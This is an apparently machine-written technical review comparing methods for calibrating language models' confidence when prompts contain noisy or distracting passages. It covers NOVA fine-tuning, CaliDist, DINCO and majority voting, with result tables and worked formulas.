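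This selection favours extreme confidence figures, because a right answer at 90% or a wrong one at 10% is usually chosen over an answer at a reasonable 60%. That could have taught the models to state only very high or very low confidence, but Liu and colleagues report that confidence was spread more smoothly after training.

### What training adds to the prompt

The fine-tuned models still receive the rules in their prompt, so the difference between NOVA and the noise-aware prompt comes from training. The table gives averages over the same four question sets as before. R1-Llama and R1-Qwen are the two DeepSeek models.

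| Model | ECE: vanilla | ECE: label-only | ECE: NOVA | AUROC: vanilla | AUROC: label-only | AUROC: NOVA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.411 | 0.353 | 0.266 | 0.605 | 0.686 | 0.751 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.366 | 0.315 | 0.264 | 0.730 | 0.722 | 0.768 |
| R1-Llama | 0.407 | 0.440 | 0.311 | 0.657 | 0.603 | 0.679 |
| R1-Qwen | 0.437 | 0.517 | 0.344 | 0.654 | 0.573 | 0.723 |
| Average | 0.405 | 0.406 | 0.296 | 0.662 | 0.646 | 0.730 |

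Average ECE fell by 0.109 compared with the vanilla prompt, a relative reduction of 27%. Liu and colleagues report the drop as 10.9%, meaning percentage points.

The noise-aware prompt alone lowered average ECE to 0.350, so it accounts for about half of the improvement. But it also lowered average AUROC, from 0.662 to 0.638, whereas NOVA raised it to 0.730. This difference is the strongest argument for training. The gain varied between models, from 0.146 for Llama to a barely statistically significant 0.022 for R1-Llama.

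The label-only column is a control in which Liu and colleagues trained the models on the same questions, answers and confidence figures, but without the reasoning. If NOVA worked only by teaching the models which figures to state, the control should have done about as well as NOVA. It improved ECE in the two instruction-tuned models but worsened it in the two reasoning models, which left the average unchanged.

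Liu and colleagues plausibly conclude that the gains come from learning to reason about noisy passages, but their control removed all of the reasoning, including the parts unrelated to noise. DeepSeek trained its two models to reason before answering, so training them on bare answers may have hurt them simply by removing that step. A better control would keep ordinary step-by-step reasoning and remove only the passage judgments and the rules.

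### Accuracy and remaining limits

Fine-tuning raised accuracy by 1.2 to 1.7 points in three of the models but lowered it by about 5 points in Llama. Since Llama's ECE still fell by 0.145, its average confidence must have dropped by about 20 points if it was overconfident throughout. On the same assumption, confidence fell by 8 to 9 points in the other three models. Nearly all of the improvement in ECE therefore came from lower confidence rather than better answers.

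Llama probably lost accuracy because of the conflict rule, which makes the model rely on its memory when passages disagree. Liu and colleagues write that this fallback doesn't hurt accuracy, which is true of the other three models. Llama's 5 extra errors per 100 answers may be acceptable in return for an AUROC of 0.751 if a person checks every low-confidence answer, but there is no benefit if nobody looks at the confidence.

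The gains carried over to real search results, even though Gemini had written the noise passages used in training. Average ECE fell from 0.492 to 0.300 with passages from Contriever, and from 0.464 to 0.318 with BM25. AUROC rose in all eight comparisons, but by only 0.001 for R1-Llama with Contriever. Average ECE also fell by 0.08 with five passages per question, although the models had trained on three.

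Liu and colleagues don't report results for the fine-tuned models with the gold passage alone, so it is unclear whether training makes a model underconfident on clean prompts. The models were also all small, and a larger one might need the training less.

Fine-tuning also requires access to the model's weights, so a company that uses a commercial model through an API often has to rely on the provider to do it. If the provider did, its customers would get better confidence figures from a single call.

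### Using distractors to test an answer

CaliDist does not require training the model. It relies on the idea that an answer that changes easily is more likely to be wrong. Jawad and Caragea found that accuracy was often above 80% or 90% on questions where added distractors rarely changed the answer, and fell sharply as changes became more common.

The model first answers the original prompt, giving answer $\hat{y}$ with confidence $p$. CaliDist then adds one distractor at a time and asks again. Each distractor promotes an answer that the model didn't choose. Some assert that the answer is right ("Wikipedia claims that the answer is"), some ask whether it could be right, and some insert a misleading comment into the problem. With $c$ possible answers and $m$ distractors for each unchosen answer, CaliDist makes $k = (c-1)m$ extra calls.

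Let $\tilde{y}_j$ be the answer to the prompt with distractor $j$, and $p'_j$ the model's confidence in it. Prediction instability is the share of answers that changed, with each change weighted by its confidence:

$$\mu = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{j=1}^{k} \mathbb{1}[\tilde{y}_j \neq \hat{y}]\; p'_j$$

Confidence instability is the difference between the original confidence and the average confidence with distractors:

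$$\delta = \Bigl|\,p - \frac{1}{k}\sum_{j=1}^{k} p'_j\,\Bigr|$$

The raw reliability score combines the two, with a tiny constant $\epsilon$ to avoid division by zero:

$$\lambda_{\text{raw}} = \frac{1-\mu}{\delta+\epsilon}$$

Suppose a model answers with 95% confidence and then sees four distractors. One distractor changes its answer, and the model gives the new answer 80% confidence. Its average confidence over the four calls is 85%. Then μ = 0.8 / 4 = 0.2, δ = 0.95 − 0.85 = 0.10, and the raw score is 0.8 / 0.10 = 8.

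To turn this score into a confidence figure, CaliDist needs about 200 held-out examples with known answers. It rescales the raw score to a value λ between 0 and 10, using the lowest and highest scores in the held-out set, and multiplies the original confidence by a factor between 0 and 1:

$$p_{\text{new}} = \frac{p}{1+e^{-\beta(\lambda-\alpha)}}$$

α and β are chosen to give the lowest Brier score on the held-out examples. Jawad and Caragea use α = 2 and β = 1 in their illustrations. With those values, if the held-out scores ran from 0 to 10, the confidence in the example would stay at about 95%. If they ran from 0 to 40, the raw score of 8 would become 2 after rescaling, and the confidence would fall to about 48%. The result depends heavily on the held-out set. Because the factor never exceeds 1, CaliDist can't correct an underconfident model.

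### How much of the gain comes from the distractors?

Jawad and Caragea report that average ECE fell from 23% to 7%. Their main tests cover seven classification and multiple-choice tasks, including topic labelling, common-sense questions and algebra problems. The table shows average ECE for the four open models, with token probabilities as the confidence measure and assertions as distractors. Temperature scaling, a standard correction, divides the model's raw scores by one number, fitted on held-out data, to make its probabilities less extreme.

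| Model | Uncorrected | Temperature scaling | CaliDist |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.152 | 0.074 | 0.044 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.263 | 0.241 | 0.038 |
| Phi-4-mini | 0.162 | 0.081 | 0.043 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 0.351 | 0.324 | 0.046 |

Temperature scaling performed strangely poorly on Qwen and Gemma. A high enough temperature can bring average confidence down to the level of guessing, so a well-fitted one should have removed most of the overconfidence. The baseline may have been too weak. Jawad and Caragea also compared CaliDist with two corrections more flexible than temperature scaling, fitted for Llama on the same number of held-out examples. CaliDist had the lowest ECE on both tasks they tried, but only by 0.005 to 0.019, and the Brier scores were close.

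Any method fitted to held-out examples can lower an overconfident model's ECE, even if it only multiplies every confidence by the same factor, which leaves AUROC unchanged. CaliDist raised Qwen3-8B's AUROC by 0.04 to 0.10 on all four tasks for which Jawad and Caragea report it, with the largest gain on topic labelling, from 0.61 to 0.71. These gains must come from the distractors, and they are the best evidence that distractors add information, although they cover only one model.

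Stated confidence improved less. Average ECE fell from 0.15–0.23 to 0.06–0.15 in the four open models but barely changed in the two commercial ones. GPT-4o mini went from 0.119 to 0.109–0.122, depending on the kind of distractor, and Gemini 2.0 Flash went from 0.127 to 0.123–0.130.

The formula suggests one possible reason. Models tend to give round numbers, so a model might give 95% on the original prompt and 95% after every distractor. Then δ is zero and the raw score is around ten billion, because ε is 10⁻¹⁰. A single such example in the held-out set would push almost every other score to nearly zero after rescaling, and CaliDist would then multiply nearly all confidence figures by the same factor. Some results fit this explanation, such as those on HellaSwag, a sentence-completion test, where the three kinds of distractor gave identical ECE and Brier scores for Qwen3-8B's stated confidence.

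### Prompts that already contain a distractor

CaliDist uses distractors to adjust a model's confidence in its answers to the original prompts. The reported scores are all for those answers, which were given without added distractors, so they don't show that CaliDist repairs confidence after irrelevant text has misled a model.

CaliDist might repair confidence when the prompt alone does not. If a stray passage makes a model weakly favor a wrong answer, another distractor could change the answer, and CaliDist would lower the confidence. But the passage stays in the prompt during every extra call. If it leads the model to the same wrong answer each time, the answer will look stable and the confidence will stay high. Running CaliDist on prompts with and without irrelevant passages would show which outcome is more common.

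The distractors attribute a wrong answer to an expert, so they resemble a user's mistaken opinion more than the sentences about Sunnyvale's parks. A model could resist these distractors and still be misled by the sentences about the parks.

For the maths problems in GSM8K, which have no answer options, Jawad and Caragea used misleading numbers close to the model's predicted answer. Llama's ECE fell from 0.167 to 0.055. But agreement among 15 samples gave an ECE of 0.061 and a much better Brier score, 0.078 compared with 0.141, so repeated sampling may be the better choice for problems like these.

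CaliDist takes fewer calls than sampling when there are few possible answers. With one distractor per wrong answer, it needs three extra calls for a question with four options and nine for a task with ten topics.

### Alternatives that the model writes itself

DINCO has the model write plausible alternatives to its own answer, which provides distractors for questions that have no fixed list of answers, such as where a mayor was born. Wang and Stengel-Eskin (2026) describe the method in *Calibrating Verbalized Confidence with Self-Generated Distractors*. They argue that a model that knows little about a subject tends to accept whatever claim it is asked about, so it may express high confidence in several claims that can't all be true.

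DINCO asks for the model's confidence in each claim separately. In simplified form, it then divides the confidence in the answer, $c_0$, by the total over the answer and its $n$ alternatives:

$$c_{\text{norm}} = \frac{c_0}{c_0 + c_1 + \dots + c_n}$$

In an invented example, a model is 90% confident that the mayor was born in Sunnyvale but, when asked separately, is also 80% confident in Saratoga and 70% in San Jose. DINCO divides the 90% by the total of 240%, which lowers the confidence in Sunnyvale to 37.5%. If the model had given the two alternatives only 5% each, the total would have been 100% and the confidence in Sunnyvale would have stayed at 90%. DINCO also considers how often the model gives the same answer when sampled repeatedly. Wang and Stengel-Eskin report that DINCO with ten calls did better than agreement among samples with 100.

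It is unclear how well normalizing works when irrelevant text in the prompt raises the model's confidence in only one answer. For example, if sentences about Sunnyvale make the model 90% confident in Sunnyvale and leave Saratoga and San Jose at 5% each, normalizing changes nothing because the three already add up to 100%.

In DINCO, a "distractor" is an alternative answer, and in Chhikara's 2025 study it is a wrong multiple-choice option. Neither method adds irrelevant context to the prompt, so the gains in these two studies are not evidence that a model can resist such context.

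### Repeated sampling

Majority voting recovers much more accuracy on GSM-IC than the ignore instruction does. Shi and colleagues sampled 20 chain-of-thought solutions per problem and took the most common answer. Accuracy on problems with an irrelevant sentence rose from 72.4% to 88.1%, about 69% of what the distraction had taken away. Voting raised accuracy on the clean problems only from 95% to 96%, so most of the benefit was specific to the distracted ones.

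Macro accuracy was still only 30%, meaning that for 70 of the 100 problems, at least one version of the irrelevant sentence led the vote to a wrong answer.

However, Shi and colleagues report that at least one of the 20 sampled solutions was correct for as many as 99.7% of the problems. If that figure applies to chain-of-thought prompting, the right answer appeared but lost the vote in at least 11.6% of cases. A good measure of confidence in each solution could help pick out the right answer in these cases, which the vote can't do because it always selects the most common one.

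Most samples can agree on a wrong answer because they all come from the same prompt. In the problem about Lucy, the model wrongly subtracts the rent her mother paid. If each solution has a 70% chance of making that mistake, a majority of 20 solutions will make it about 95% of the time, so voting makes the error more likely. About 70% of the samples will agree on the wrong answer.

Unlike Shi and colleagues, Liu and colleagues used the share of votes to measure confidence, and they did so with noisy passages. The table compares agreement in the original models with the confidence the same models stated after fine-tuning.

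| Model | ECE: agreement, no training | ECE: stated, after NOVA | AUROC: agreement, no training | AUROC: stated, after NOVA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.342 | 0.266 | 0.660 | 0.751 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.414 | 0.264 | 0.613 | 0.768 |
| R1-Llama | 0.190 | 0.311 | 0.710 | 0.679 |
| R1-Qwen | 0.170 | 0.344 | 0.709 | 0.723 |

For the two reasoning models, counting matching answers gave a much lower ECE than fine-tuning, with a similar AUROC. A developer who can make several calls per question may therefore not need to fine-tune such a model. For the two instruction-tuned models, fine-tuning was clearly better on both measures.

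Agreement failed on StrategyQA, the set of yes-or-no questions, which the averages do not show. Its ECE was 0.39 to 0.50 across the four models, and its AUROC was between 0.50 and 0.55, which is close to guessing. On the other three sets, its ECE was no more than 0.14 in the reasoning models. A likely explanation is that the samples repeat the same error, since the counterfactual passages for a yes-or-no question all support the same wrong answer.

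Combining the two methods had mixed results. When Liu and colleagues measured agreement in the fine-tuned models, Llama's ECE fell to 0.177, well below that of either method alone. But its AUROC was 0.677, lower than that of its stated confidence. In R1-Qwen, fine-tuning left the ECE of agreement at 0.170 and reduced its AUROC from 0.709 to 0.533.
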